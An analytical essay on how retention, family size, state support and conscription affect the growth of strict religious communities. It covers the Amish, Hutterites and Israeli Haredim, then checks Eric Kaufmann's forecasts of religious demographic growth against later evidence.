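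The same calculation suggests that earlier Amish families were larger. Growth of 3.5% a year requires 7.4 children per woman if a quarter of the children leave, but 6.2 if a tenth leave. The Amish grew at about this rate throughout the twentieth century, while the share leaving fell steeply in several settlements. Average family size could therefore have fallen by about one child without slowing growth.

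Family size also varies by affiliation. The most conservative groups, such as the Swartzentruber Amish, generally have the largest families, and New Order families tend to be smaller. Farming families have usually been larger than those in which the father works for wages. Larger families add to the stricter churches' advantage in retention. If Andy Weaver women had seven children each and New Order women had five, then at the Holmes County retention rates of 97% and 60%, the Andy Weaver churches would multiply by 3.4 in a generation and the New Order by 1.5. Because the churches with larger families would make up a growing share of the Amish, the average Amish family could stay the same size for decades even if families in every affiliation were slowly getting smaller.

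### The Hutterites

The Hutterites once had even larger families than the Amish. Much of that difference has since disappeared, although the Hutterites still live apart from the wider society. A few hundred of them settled in colonies in Dakota Territory in the 1870s, and their colonies are now mostly on the plains of western Canada and the northern United States.

Hutterite colonies grew from 443 members in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, according to Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer's *The Social Biology of Very High Fertility Among the Hutterites* (1953). Nearly all of the increase came from births, and the population doubled about every 16 years. Married women who had reached the end of their childbearing years had more than ten children on average.

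Several conditions made the Hutterites' high fertility possible. Almost everyone married, usually in their early twenties, and the church forbade contraception. The colonies had access to modern medicine, so few children died. Each colony also fed, housed and taught every child out of common funds, so another baby did not make its parents poorer. Hutterite fertility was so close to the highest ever recorded for a whole population that the demographer Ansley Coale used it as the standard for measuring how much married couples elsewhere limited births.

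By the end of the century, the average Hutterite family had perhaps five children. The exact figure is uncertain because the evidence for recent decades comes largely from studies of particular colonies or branches, but family size clearly fell.

Later marriage explains part of the change. In 1980, the sociologist Karl Peter stressed that Hutterites were waiting longer to marry, and since women had their children at close intervals, each year's delay could reduce the number they had by almost half a birth. Contraception explains more of it. Women began to stop having children in their thirties instead of their forties, sometimes through sterilisation on medical advice. Katherine White's study of a colony in the Dariusleut, one of the main Hutterite branches, documented the use of birth control there in 2002.

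The reasons couples wanted to stop having children are harder to establish. Machines had taken over much of the work that large families once did, so young men waited longer for positions of responsibility. A colony that outgrew its farm had to pay for a second one, which gave its leaders a reason to welcome slower growth. Doctors also warned women about the risks of many pregnancies, and some women wanted fewer.

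The Hutterites' birth rate fell even though they kept common ownership, plain dress, their German dialect and separate colonies. This weakens the case that insularity by itself protects a high birth rate. A closed community can restrict television and outside friendships, but it still buys machinery and takes its members to the doctor. Defenders of the insularity argument could reply that medical advice is also an outside influence, and that the Hutterites' high birth rate lasted as long as couples ignored it.

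### Internet, work and study among the Haredim

Haredim have much more contact with the surrounding society than Hutterites do, and that contact is increasing. Cahaner and Malach report that 28% of Haredi adults used the internet in 2008–09 and 69% in 2023–24, compared with 94% of other Jews today. The Haredi share stayed just over 40% for several years, then jumped from 43% in 2016–17 to 68% in 2021–22, a period that includes the pandemic.

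Online, Haredim mainly use email and government services, and relatively few use social media or play games, according to Israel National News. Their personal contact with outsiders is still limited. NEWSru.co.il's *Опубликованы актуальные данные о положении ультраортодоксального сектора* (2026), citing a newspaper supplement, reports that only 30% of Haredim have regular dealings with secular Jews, compared with 70% of religious Zionists.

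Women's lives have changed more than men's. Just over half of Haredi women had jobs in 2002, and 81% do now, almost the same share as among other Jewish women. The share of Haredi girls taking at least one of the state's school-leaving exams rose from 31% in 2008–09 to 77% in 2022–23. Among boys it is 16%. The number of Haredi students in higher education roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2025, to about 19,000. According to Regev and Miletzky, 16% of Haredi women now have a degree, as do nearly 19% of those in their early thirties.

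Internet use cannot explain much of the fall in Haredi fertility so far. The decline began after 2003, when few Haredim were online. Internet use rose sharply only later, and fertility barely changed during and after that rise. It is too early to see whether growing up with the internet at home affects family size.

Women's employment fits the timing better, since it rose as fertility fell. But about half of Haredi women already had jobs when fertility was at its peak, so having a job is compatible with having seven children. Many of those women worked short hours, often as teachers in Haredi schools. Regev and Miletzky suggest that newer jobs affect fertility more, because the longer training encourages women to marry later and the work leaves them less time afterwards. Israel also cut child allowances at about the time fertility began to fall.

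Comparing groups of Haredim doesn't show whether education lowers fertility either. Only 6.5% of women in the Hasidic groups other than Chabad have degrees, and Hasidic fertility is the highest of any stream. Haredi women in Petah Tikva, where Haredim are more integrated in education and work, average 4.4 children. Education may lead women to have fewer children, or less strict families may be more likely to send their daughters to college and to expect fewer grandchildren. To find out, researchers would need to follow women from school onwards and see whether those who later studied or changed jobs had already wanted smaller families.

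Education and work have not lowered birth rates among Israeli Jews as they usually do elsewhere. Gould (2025), in *Community Pressure Drives Population Pressure*, argues that schooling, economic development, women's empowerment and contraception don't adequately explain birth rates there, and looks instead at how people influence one another's family sizes. Spitzer notes that even secular Jewish women in Israel have more children than women in any other country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. A Haredi woman who had as many children as her secular colleagues would have about two, more than an Amish woman who did the same.

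### What a growing group passes on

The Hutterites handed down common ownership of property more reliably than they handed down families of ten. They may never have valued having ten children for its own sake. Their church taught them to accept the children God sent, and family size fell when couples came to see some forms of birth control as permissible, though their creed did not change. Selection on values would favour the belief that keeps families large. For the Hutterites, that belief was a rule against contraception, and it gave way while the rest of Hutterite life continued.

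Regev and Miletzky believe that Haredim still hold to the ideal of the large family and are adapting to what they can afford. If they are right, a couple who wanted seven children but stopped at five might have had seven had they been better off. But their daughters will grow up among families with five children, and may come to think of five as many and three as reasonable. This could happen without anyone leaving the community, and its members would still call large families a blessing. Birth rates don't show whether people want fewer children or are having fewer than they want. Surveys asking successive generations how many children they hoped for would be better evidence.

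The Haredi population is also changing in opposite directions. State-Haredi schools, which teach a state curriculum alongside religious study, had 1,322 primary pupils in 2014 and 23,918 in 2026, or almost 8% of all Haredi primary pupils. Regev and Miletzky attribute this more to money and job prospects than to a change in ideology. But the number of men and boys in full-time religious study also rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, much faster than the Haredi population grew.

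Stricter communities should grow faster because their families are larger. Israel has about 384,000 Hasidim outside Chabad and 424,000 Sephardi Haredim. If both groups had the same age structure, retained the same share of their children and kept their present birth rates, Hasidim would outnumber Sephardim by about 20% after one generation.

In 1955 Sephardi women had an average of seven children and Hasidic women had four, so a forecaster then would have expected Sephardi families to remain larger. Sephardi fertility instead fell to 4.9 in the 1970s, climbed back to 6.9 and fell again, and the Hasidim overtook them. Both streams kept their names, but the stream with the larger families changed in less than two generations.

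## Land, work, state support and conscription

The population models hold birth rates and retention constant as a community grows. But a larger community needs more houses, jobs and money. If these become scarce, or outsiders stop helping to provide them, couples may have fewer children and more young people may leave. The Amish pay for most of their growth themselves, while Israel's Haredim depend heavily on the state.

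### Amish land and the move off the farm

Amish parents traditionally hoped to settle their sons on farms. One household can work about 80 acres with horses. A family with seven children can't divide a farm that size, so it has to buy more land. In the old settlements, Amish buyers bid against one another as well as against developers. Good farmland in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has sold for more than $20,000 an acre, so an 80-acre farm there can cost more than $1.6 million.

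Land is scarce near the old settlements but plentiful in the country as a whole. A church district generally has 20 to 40 households, according to Elizabethtown College. At 30 each, the 3,285 districts contain about 100,000 households. If every household farmed 80 acres, they would need about 8 million acres, slightly more than all the farmland in Pennsylvania but less than 1% of American farmland. If the number of households doubled twice more, they would need less than 4%.

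Amish families can move to cheaper land, and many do. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and no existing settlement dissolved. The net gain since 2017 was 197, or about 22 a year. The number of new settlements is a poor measure of land shortage, though, because cheap, fertile land is only one motive for moving. Elizabethtown College also lists specialised non-farm work, rural isolation, a friendlier local government or climate, being near relatives or like-minded churches, and getting away from a church quarrel.

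New settlements also take in only a small part of each year's growth. At a little over four people per household, the 10,245 people added in the past year make up about 2,400 households. If each of the 43 new settlements began with ten families, together they would have taken in 430 of those households. Most of the others had to make a living in existing settlements. In the largest of these, most men no longer farm. They build furniture, sheds and houses, or run shops. In northern Indiana, many work in factories that make recreational vehicles.

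A workshop needs an acre or two rather than a farm's 80, so the move into trades has largely stopped land prices from limiting Amish growth. It has also tied the Amish more closely to the wider economy. In the recession that began in 2008, vehicle factories laid off thousands of workers, many of them Amish.

The effect of non-farm work on family size is less clear. Farming families tend to be larger, but this is only a correlation. The strictest affiliations hold on to farming most firmly, so their churches' teaching could explain both the farming and the larger families. Couples who want many children may also try harder to get a farm. A better test would take similar couples in the same affiliation and compare those who bought a farm with those who were outbid.

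The main counter-examples concern retention. The share of young people leaving the church fell to about 5% both in Geauga, where many men moved from farming into other work over the same period, and in Elkhart-LaGrange, at the centre of Indiana's vehicle industry. If losing the farm drove young people out, that share should have risen as farming declined. These are correlations too, and something else may have kept young people in, but they make it unlikely that non-farm work greatly reduces retention.

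Choy argues that the prospect of inheriting property helps to keep children in the church. If so, the type of non-farm work may matter more, because a son can inherit a workshop or a farm but not a factory job. Fewer children should then leave the church in settlements of small businesses than in settlements of wage workers.

Amish growth places fairly little burden on the host society. The Amish pay income and property taxes, including taxes for public schools that most of their children don't attend. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the federal pension system, so they neither pay into it nor draw from it. As pacifists they refuse to fight, so during the Vietnam War draft boards assigned Amish men to civilian work. The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973.

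### Haredi work and income

The cost of Haredi growth is a central political issue in Israel, largely because so many Haredi men study instead of working. According to Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2025), 54% of Haredi men aged 25 to 66 have jobs, compared with 87% of other Jewish men. The Haredi rate rose from about a third in 2002 to 52% in 2015 and has barely changed since. Cahaner and Malach attribute the rise to economic need and government policy.

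Haredi households had an average gross income of 14,816 new Israeli shekels (NIS) a month in 2022, compared with NIS 24,466 for other Jewish households. Recent news reports convert at a little over three shekels to the dollar. Because Haredi families are larger, the gap per person is proportionally wider, with NIS 4,027 after tax compared with NIS 8,307. Many Haredi households live on one wage, almost always earned by the wife in a low-paid job with short hours.

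A third of Haredi families were poor in 2023, compared with 14% of other Jewish families, but the poverty rate overstates their hardship. Haredi households were slightly less likely than the national average to have trouble affording enough good food (25% compared with 27%). Haredim live thriftily, and shops that cater to them sell cheaply. Community funds lend money without interest, 89% of Haredi adults give money to the community, and 40% of Haredim volunteer, compared with 23% of other Jews.

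Other taxpayers still cover much of the cost. The average Haredi household pays a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as the average non-Haredi household, and the state helps fund its children's schools and the father's studies.

Unmarried Haredi men study in yeshivas, and married men in institutions called kollels. Cahaner and Malach say student numbers rose 83% between 2013 and 2023, though the yearly figures in their chart imply 73%. They think the rise probably came from more generous state support, which also stopped the movement of Haredi men into work.

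### Berman's model of subsidy and sacrifice

The economist Eli Berman, in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, asked why fathers in poor families choose study over work. When he wrote in the 1990s, 60% of Haredi men of prime working age in Israel were in yeshiva. Students could defer military service, which gave young men a reason to stay, but most continued to study long after the army had lost interest in drafting them. Piety also seems an incomplete explanation, because Haredi men from the same streams in other countries seldom study full-time past 25.

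Berman argues that study signals commitment. A Haredi community works as a kind of insurance club and, like the churches in Iannaccone's argument, would suffer if half-hearted families joined and gave little back. Because members can't observe commitment directly, they judge it by the years a man has spent studying when he could have been earning.

To see what a subsidy does in such a club, suppose membership is worth 100 to a committed family and 60 to a half-hearted one, and each year of study costs a family 10 in lost wages. The community has to expect at least six years of study, at a cost of 60, to keep half-hearted families out. At six years, committed families come out 40 ahead.

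Now suppose the state pays each member family 30. Membership is then worth 90 to a half-hearted family, so six years of study no longer deters it, and the community has to require nine. A committed family receives 130 in benefits and gives up 90, which leaves it 40 ahead, no better off than before the payment. This could happen without anyone planning it, if parents looking for a son-in-law came to expect more years of study.

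If the state instead pays 30 to every family, inside or outside the community, joining brings no extra money. Six years of study is then still enough to keep half-hearted families out, and members keep the full 30. Berman concludes that policies that treat members and potential members equally could make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

The rise in student numbers fits Berman's model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that more men study when the state pays them to. The model also predicts that the community gains little from the money. Cahaner and Malach found that Haredi poverty has fallen considerably since 2015, which counts somewhat against this prediction, although more Haredi women also took jobs over the same period.

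According to JNS's *Israel's political parties explained*, Haredi leaders see religious study as a contribution to the survival of the Jewish people and believe the state should therefore support it. On that view, the extra study is not a waste, and a subsidy that leads more men to study has done what it should.

### When Israel cut child allowances

Researchers can use changes in Israel's child allowances to test whether state support affects family size. The state pays mothers a monthly sum for each child under 18, regardless of family income. Before 2003, the payment for a third child was almost double that for a second, and the payment for a fourth was almost double that for a third. A new coalition without the Haredi parties then introduced a flat rate for every child born from 1 June 2003.

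A cut of this kind could reduce births in two ways. It leaves parents with less money, which economists call an income effect. It also raises the cost of having another child, because that child will bring in less money.

Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov (2013), in *Financial Incentives and Fertility*, followed more than 300,000 Israeli women from 1999 to 2005, as child allowances changed. Women had more children when the payment for the next child was higher. Family income had only a small effect, which was negative among poorer families. The size of the payment also affected older women, who have less time to make up for a delay, so Cohen and colleagues think some women ended up with fewer children rather than just having them later.

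Toledano, Frish and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Child Allowances on Fertility*, used records from 1994 to 2007 to estimate how allowances affected births in each group. The average allowance for later-born children raised a married Haredi woman's chance of giving birth by about 3%. The effect was 6–7% for Arab women and zero for other Jewish women.

For Haredi women, whose fertility rate was about 7.3 children in 2003, 3% is roughly 0.2 children per woman. Their fertility fell by 1.1 children over the next twenty years, so abolishing the extra payments would explain only about a fifth of the fall. The government only reduced the payments, which would explain even less.

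*Adjustments to Reduced Cash Transfers* (Gershoni, Gihleb and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest design. It compares families whose fourth or later child was born within 70 days before or after the cutoff. The government published the details only in late April 2003, so parents could not have timed a pregnancy around them. In 2004 a mother of four received NIS 1,048 a month if her youngest was born in May 2003 and NIS 616 if the child was born in June. Families whose child was born after the cutoff lost an average of about NIS 32,000 over ten and a half years.

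Jewish families who lost this money had no fewer children over the next ten years than those who kept it. The estimated effect was slightly positive but could have been zero. Arab families who lost it had 0.11 fewer children, a 1.8% drop from an average of 6.1. Jewish parents who lost the money did not work noticeably more, but they became about 4% more likely to send their children aged 5 to 12 to Haredi schools. This effect was about twice as large for boys as for girls.

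Haredi schools often offer longer days, free lunches and cheap after-school care, and many recruit pupils from outside the community. Gershoni and colleagues describe these schools as a religious safety net. Boys in families affected by the allowance cut later dropped out of high school more often, were 4.6 percentage points less likely to enter further education, and were more likely to marry by 20. The cut thus seems to have moved some children towards a Haredi way of life, a form of horizontal transmission that favours the community.

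Berman's model would predict this. Parents received the old allowance wherever their children went to school, but children got the free lunches only at schools that offered them. When the state cut the general payment but kept funding Haredi schools, Haredi institutions became relatively more attractive to poor families.

The study doesn't show that money has no effect on Haredi births. Its finding applies to all the Jewish families together, and only 54% of them were Haredi. Families on both sides of the date would receive the same allowance for any later child, so the comparison measures the income effect but not the price effect. A small income effect and a modest price effect would be consistent with all three studies.

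These estimates would not fully capture a change in what a whole community regards as normal. *Private and Social Incentives for Fertility* attributes the rise in fertility among Haredi women of European or Israeli descent, from about three children to six, to what couples wanted, the large allowances Israel introduced in the 1970s, and a wish to conform to the group. If couples aim for the family size they see around them, an allowance that leads a few to have another child can gradually lead others to do the same. Comparing neighbours misses this because they share the same norm, so the long-run effect could be well above 3%.

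### The argument from scale

In 1948 Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, allowed about 400 yeshiva students to defer military service, which had almost no effect on other Israelis. Some 66,000 men of military age now benefit, a record according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *Israel court orders gov't to penalise ultra-Orthodox Jews who refuse draft*. At this scale, the arrangement affects how long other Israelis serve.

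The same reasoning applies to taxes and skills. A small community can rely on the host society's soldiers, taxpayers, doctors and engineers because outsiders greatly outnumber its members. A community that makes up 1% of the population has 99 outsiders per member. At 14% there are about six, and at 32%, the official projection for Haredim in 2065, there are about two.

The table gives a rough idea of the burden. It assumes that an army needs a fixed number of soldiers, that conscripts would serve 30 months if everybody served, and that no community members serve. It also assumes that the state needs an average of 100 in tax per household and that member households pay a third as much as others, as Haredi households do now.

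| Community's share | Months served by each outsider | Tax per outside household |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.3 | 101 |
| 14% | 34.9 | 110 |
| 32% | 44.1 | 127 |
| 50% | 60 | 150 |

The burden grows slowly at first and then quickly. The economist Dan Ben-David fears it could become unbearable, and warns in Prospect's *An Orthodox challenge* that "we could lose the country" unless Haredi education changes and more Haredim work.

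In the population models, a community with five children per woman and 85% retention would eventually make up 78% of the population if nothing else changed. But a community that size couldn't rely on everyone else to staff the army, the hospitals and the power stations. Some of its sons would have to become soldiers and engineers, and their schooling and work would expose them to ways of life that the community now keeps at a distance.

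The table holds everyone's behaviour fixed, though, and the rise in Haredi employment since 2002 shows that behaviour can change. The community could train its own doctors and soldiers as it grew. This might not reduce birth rates much, since many Haredi women had jobs when families were at their largest. The argument from scale gives good reason to expect the Haredi way of life to change, but it doesn't show that growth will stop.

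The Amish are about 0.1% of the population, so they are far from this point. Even if they doubled five times while the rest of the population stayed the same size, they would be only about 3% of the total.

### The conscription dispute since 2024

Military service has tested the argument from scale in practice. The legal basis for the Haredi exemption expired in June 2023, a few months before the Hamas attack of 7 October and the war that followed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had to conscript eligible Haredi men and could no longer fund yeshivas for students whom the law required to enlist.

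The institutions are losing an estimated NIS 650 million a year in funding, according to The Times of Israel's *Election aftermath is testing Haredi parties' bond with Netanyahu*. Some of the better-known yeshivas have replaced the money with donations, and senior rabbis have gone abroad to raise more. Smaller institutions have struggled, and some have raised their fees sharply.

In November 2025 the court gave the government 45 days to produce an enforcement policy, but the government did not produce one. A bill to let students defer service until they became exempt at 26, and to set recruitment targets for the wider Haredi population, also stalled. In April 2026 the court ordered that men who avoided service lose their municipal tax discounts. It also required ministers to decide how to make housing discounts and subsidised daycare depend on compliance with the draft, and to consider withdrawing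 public transport discounts. Moshe Gafni, a senior Haredi politician, replied that the court was systematically harming Torah scholars, whom he called "the foundation of our existence as a people", according to JNS's *Israeli Supreme Court orders concrete measures against Haredi draft evaders*.

Parliament instead tried to stop the arrests by passing a law on 14 July 2026 that suspended enforcement against full-time students until 30 November. The High Court froze the law less than a day later (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*). The judges questioned why enforcement should stop for only one part of the population.

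Enforcement has remained weak. By September, 110,330 people had ignored enlistment orders or skipped the steps before enlistment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AG urges High Court to impose further restrictions on haredi draft evaders*. The army estimated that about four fifths of them were Haredi. Yet the authorities carried out no planned arrest operations between July and mid-October, partly because the army and the police disagreed over who should supply the personnel. Police came across 192 wanted men by chance but let them go with instructions to report to the military police.

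The financial measures have also moved slowly. New rules deny daycare subsidies to the families of Haredi men who avoid the draft, but *Daycare subsidy battle returns to Supreme Court* (Israel National News, 2026) reported a fresh legal challenge to the rules in early November. Later that month, the court gave a new interior minister 30 days to decide on the property-tax discounts, according to *CLOCK IS TICKING* (The Yeshiva World).

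The state reported that Haredi enlistment rose to about 4,298 recruits. Cahaner and Malach counted 2,560 in 2024, and they add that most recruits the army classes as Haredi no longer identify as Haredi. It is unclear whether service draws young men away from the community or mainly attracts those who have already left. If it draws them away, effective conscription could lower retention, which would affect Haredi growth more directly than losing a tax discount.

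### Votes and their limits

A growing community also gains voters, who can protect its exemptions and funding. The two main Haredi parties are Shas, which is largely Sephardi, and United Torah Judaism, which represents Hasidic and Lithuanian Haredim. Their combined share of the vote rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. The 2022 result gave them 18 of parliament's 120 seats, more than a quarter of the seats held by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition.

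Population growth explains only part of that strength. Most Haredim are too young to vote, and Cahaner and Malach's figures imply that Haredim make up about 9% of Israelis aged 20 and over. Shas has long attracted traditional Sephardi Jews who don't live as Haredim, and these voters can stop supporting the party.

In Israel's election of 27 October 2026, Shas fell from 8.25% of the vote to 5.26%, according to Ynet's *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats*, which suggests that Shas lost religious and traditional supporters because of its firm stand against conscription. United Torah Judaism gained about 31,700 votes, but turnout rose so much that its share also fell. Ynet's figures imply that the two parties together won about 10.7% of the vote. Shas won six seats and United Torah Judaism seven, according to The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026).

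Few Haredi voters turned to new parties. With 86.5% of the votes counted, a party for working Haredim had about 9,000 votes and one for men who refuse the draft had about 9,500, according to Ynet's *Shas and United Torah Judaism fear further losses*. Both parties complained of intimidation and missing ballot slips, so the results may understate how many Haredim wanted an alternative.

The Haredi parties lost seats but kept much of their bargaining power. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, two Arab-led parties won 19, and the opposition bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former head of the army, won 48. Eisenkot's bloc had promised to enforce conscription, but with the 13 Haredi seats it would have exactly the 61 needed for a majority. One party in the bloc had made its coalition deal conditional on Haredi support for a draft law, according to JNS's *Eisenkot says bloc agreed on coalition deals, will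 move to form government* (2026).

On 3 December negotiators for Eisenkot's party and United Torah Judaism agreed on a framework, though reports of its terms conflict. World Israel News' *Eisenkot offers sweeping Torah student exemptions in bid to form government* (2026) describes a permanent exemption for full-time Torah students, with no quotas or sanctions on their institutions. The exemption would be written into a Basic Law, which has constitutional status in Israel. Haredi men who were not studying would have to enlist, and the new government would suspend arrests at once. Baruch and Brandwein (2026), in *Eisenkot backs down against haredi demands*, report an enlistment target of 50%. Israel National News' *Eisenkot's sweeping offer to the haredim* (2026) adds that Eisenkot offered United Torah Judaism powers to block legislation and the state budget.

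Nobody had signed the agreement by that evening. The party's senior rabbis still had to approve it, and they had rejected negotiated frameworks twice before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ agree on haredi draft framework pending spiritual leaders' approval* (2026). Eisenkot had until Sunday, 6 December, to announce a government or ask for another 14 days.

If the reports are right, Eisenkot offered a seven-seat party more than Netanyahu's government had delivered when the Haredi parties held 18 seats. That bargaining power comes from a divided parliament as much as from Haredi numbers, and it disappears when a coalition can govern without the Haredi parties, as in 2003. A Basic Law would be harder to reverse than an ordinary budget decision, but it would settle only who has to serve. Taxes would still have to fund schools and study, and at present rates of pay and employment,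 each additional Haredi household would contribute a third as much as other households.

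## Long-run forecasts and how the early ones turned out

Claims about selection on values concern generations or centuries, but some forecasts are now old enough to check. Kaufmann published the fullest one in 2010, and it covered Christians and Muslims as well as Jews.

### Kaufmann's argument

Kaufmann observed that religious people have more children than secular people, and that the strictest believers have the most. Strict groups also keep most of their children in the faith, often because they live and socialise apart from others. Moderate congregations have smaller families and weaker boundaries, so Kaufmann expected them to lose ground to both secularism and fundamentalism. He expected society as a whole to become more religious over time, mainly through births rather than mass conversions or a sudden change in the cultural mood.

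Kaufmann accepted that Western societies were still becoming less religious. His later essay for the Institute for Family Studies, *Why is secularization likely to stall in America by 2050?*, compares this process to a treadmill. The speed is the rate at which people leave religion, and the incline is the higher birth rate of religious people, so the secular share of the population holds steady only if people keep leaving religion. Americans who attend church regularly have about half a child more than those who never do. For now, departures outweigh that advantage, but Kaufmann expects them to slow because casual believers leave first and those who remain are more committed. He also expects immigrants, who come mostly from religious countries, to add to the number of believers.

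Kaufmann expected Europe to start becoming more religious some time after 2020, while his interviewer at MercatorNet put the reversal of secularism at around mid-century. The forecast is still hard to refute on either date. But Kaufmann also named groups that should have been growing all along.

In *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Juniewicz (2022) checked the book's predictions twelve years later. She found fairly strong evidence that strict believers are growing relative to moderates within a religion, especially in Christianity and Judaism. She found much less evidence that believers are growing relative to everyone else within a country, except in Israel. The world may still become more religious, even if believers don't outgrow their secular neighbours in any country, because secular East Asia has very few births and religious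 Africa has many.

### Five groups that Kaufmann expected to grow

**American evangelicals.** White evangelical Protestants fell from about 17% of American adults in 2013 to 13% in 2025, according to PRRI (2026), a polling organisation. Part of the fall reflects the shrinking white share of the population. But younger Americans are also less likely than their elders to be evangelical, the opposite of what growth through births would produce. Fertility and retention both fell, and evangelicals had little room for a decline in either. A group with 2.2 children per woman grows from within only if it keeps more than 91% of its children, which few churches manage when young adults can leave simply by no longer attending.

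**Quiverfull**, a movement within American evangelicalism, rejects birth control and is named after a psalm that compares children to arrows in a quiver. Kaufmann acknowledged that its core was only tens of thousands of people, but he expected it to influence the one to three million evangelicals he counted in the homeschooling community. A core of 50,000 in 2010 that doubled every 18 years would reach 1.6 million by 2100, less than 1% of the present US population. The forecast therefore depended on the movement persuading other families, a form of horizontal transmission.

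There is little sign that this happened. The share of American pupils taught at home rose from 2.2% in 2003 to 3.3% in 2016, then fell to 2.8% in 2019. In 2016 only 16% of homeschooling parents gave religious instruction as their main reason. Vision Forum, one of the Quiverfull movement's central organisations, closed in 2013 after its leader resigned in a scandal. Homeschooling is a crude proxy for the movement's size, and nobody has measured how many children Quiverfull families have or how many of those children keep their parents' views, so it is impossible to say whether fertility or retention was lower than expected.

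**Mormons.** Kaufmann cited a projection by the sociologist Rodney Stark that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints would have 63 million members by 2080 if it grew by 30% a decade. Membership rose by 18% between 2010 and 2020, from about 14.1 million to 16.7 million. The church would now have to grow by 25% a decade to reach 63 million by 2080. At 18% a decade, it would have about 46 million. But the number of children the church added to its rolls fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced it further.

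Fertility and retention also weakened among Mormons. Kaufmann's essay cites an average of 3.4 children for Mormon women in 2015, compared with 2.1 for American women in general. That figure counts completed families, so it mostly reflects births from earlier decades. Birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in Utah, which is about two thirds Mormon. By 2020 the rate in Utah County, which is almost 90% Mormon, was lower than the 2010 rate in the more mixed Salt Lake County. With 3.4 children per woman, a church can lose 41% of its children without shrinking, but that share falls as families get smaller. Those who remain are still devout. Gallup lists Latter-day Saints among the six groups of Americans most likely to call religion very important.

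**Finnish Laestadians.** Laestadians belong to a conservative Lutheran revival movement, and in the 1980s they had about 5.5 children per woman. Finland publishes no current rate for them, but in Larsmö, a town of about 5,500 where many of them live, births in 2019 and 2020 implied a rate of 3 to 3.5. The town's figure includes other residents, which explains some of the difference, but Laestadian fertility has probably still fallen a long way. Retention is harder to judge. The town has far fewer young adults than teenagers, but people who leave at 19 may be going to university or to another Laestadian town rather than leaving the movement. The movement appears to be growing slowly. Larsmö's population would take about 45 years to double at its recent growth rate.

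**Dutch Orthodox Calvinists.** In Urk and Staphorst, two strongholds of strict Calvinism in the Netherlands, the number of births has stayed flat for about 30 years, while national births fell by about 15%. Family size in the most Calvinist region had begun to converge on the national average by the early 2000s. The Calvinist party SGP has stayed at about 2% of the national vote. A group with larger families than its neighbours should gain share over several decades if its children stay. The party's flat vote suggests that some leave, although they may have stayed in the group and vote for another party.

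### Has secularisation stopped in America?

For decades, surveys showed Americans becoming less religious. That decline has paused, according to Pew Research Center's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026). The table shows the percentage of adults who gave each answer.

| Year | Identify with a religion | Pray daily | Call religion very important | Attend at least monthly |
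|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 83 | 58 | 56 | not comparable |
| 2014 | 77 | 55 | 53 | not comparable |
| 2020 | 71 | 48 | 45 | 33 |
| 2026 | 70 | 47 | 44 | 34 |

PRRI also found that the share of Americans with no religion has levelled off, after rising from 21% in 2013 to 28% in 2025, according to Christian Today's *New study casts doubt on talk of religious revival in US*. Gallup's figures show less of a pause, with a new high of 24% in 2025 after four years at 21% or 22%, according to Christian Today's *Religious ‘nones’ reach record high in US*.

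The pause does not appear to be Kaufmann's forecast coming true early. *Secularism, fundamentalism or Catholicism* (Skirbekk, Kaufmann and Goujon, 2010) projects that the non-religious share of Americans will peak before 2043, because secular people have few children and immigrants tend to be religious. If births had caused the pause, each new generation of adults would be more religious than the one before. But *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who identified with a religion fell from 74% in 2007 to 63% in 2014 and 56% in 2023–24.

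The change came among people who were already adults. Every generation used to become less religious as it aged, but none has since 2020. Kaufmann's idea that casual believers have already left would explain this, but so would a temporary effect of the pandemic.

Religious affiliation may also have kept falling during the apparent pause. About 7% of American adults die over six years. If 83% of them had a religion, like the oldest adults in Pew's surveys, and 56% of the young people replacing them do, the share of all adults with a religion would fall by about two points. A change that small is hard to distinguish from the usual variation between surveys, and the measured share did fall by one point.

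Reports of a revival among the young rest mainly on attendance. Pew Research Center found that 41% of adults aged about 18 to 22 attend services at least monthly, compared with 33% of all adults. That result comes from 443 people and has a margin of error of nearly six points. In 2007, the youngest adults also attended slightly more often than the next-oldest group, probably because many still lived with their parents, but their attendance then fell faster.

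A competing projection from Pew Research Center (2022) also allowed for religious differences in fertility, and used a survey of 1,811 pairs of parents and teenagers to estimate how often children inherit a religion. The non-religious share still grows in every scenario, and Christians could fall to as little as a third of the population, according to The Independent's *US will no longer have Christian majority by 2070, study reveals*. The two teams differ mainly in how many people they expect to leave religion, and for how long.

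In the earlier forecast, Skirbekk and colleagues expected Hispanic Catholics to grow from 10% of Americans in 2003 to 18% in 2043 if fertility and migration trends continued. Hispanic fertility has since fallen below replacement level, and fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers call themselves Catholic. The earlier birth rates also overstated how many children Hispanic women would have, because many women have a child soon after they migrate. This raises the total fertility rate for a few years without making the final family much larger.

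### Two centuries of larger religious families in France

Kaufmann argues that people leaving a religion generally matter most in the short run, and births in the long run. France shows that the short run can last for centuries. French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, well before the rest of Europe's, and there is growing evidence that they fell first in the less religious districts. Devout French families have had more children than secular ones for most of the time since, yet France is now one of the least religious countries in the world.

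A moderate rate of leaving is enough to produce this result. Suppose women in a small devout minority have 2.5 children each and other women have 1.8. If every child kept the parents' faith, the minority would grow about fourteenfold relative to everyone else over eight generations. If 28% of its children left in each generation, its share would not grow, and any higher rate would reduce it.

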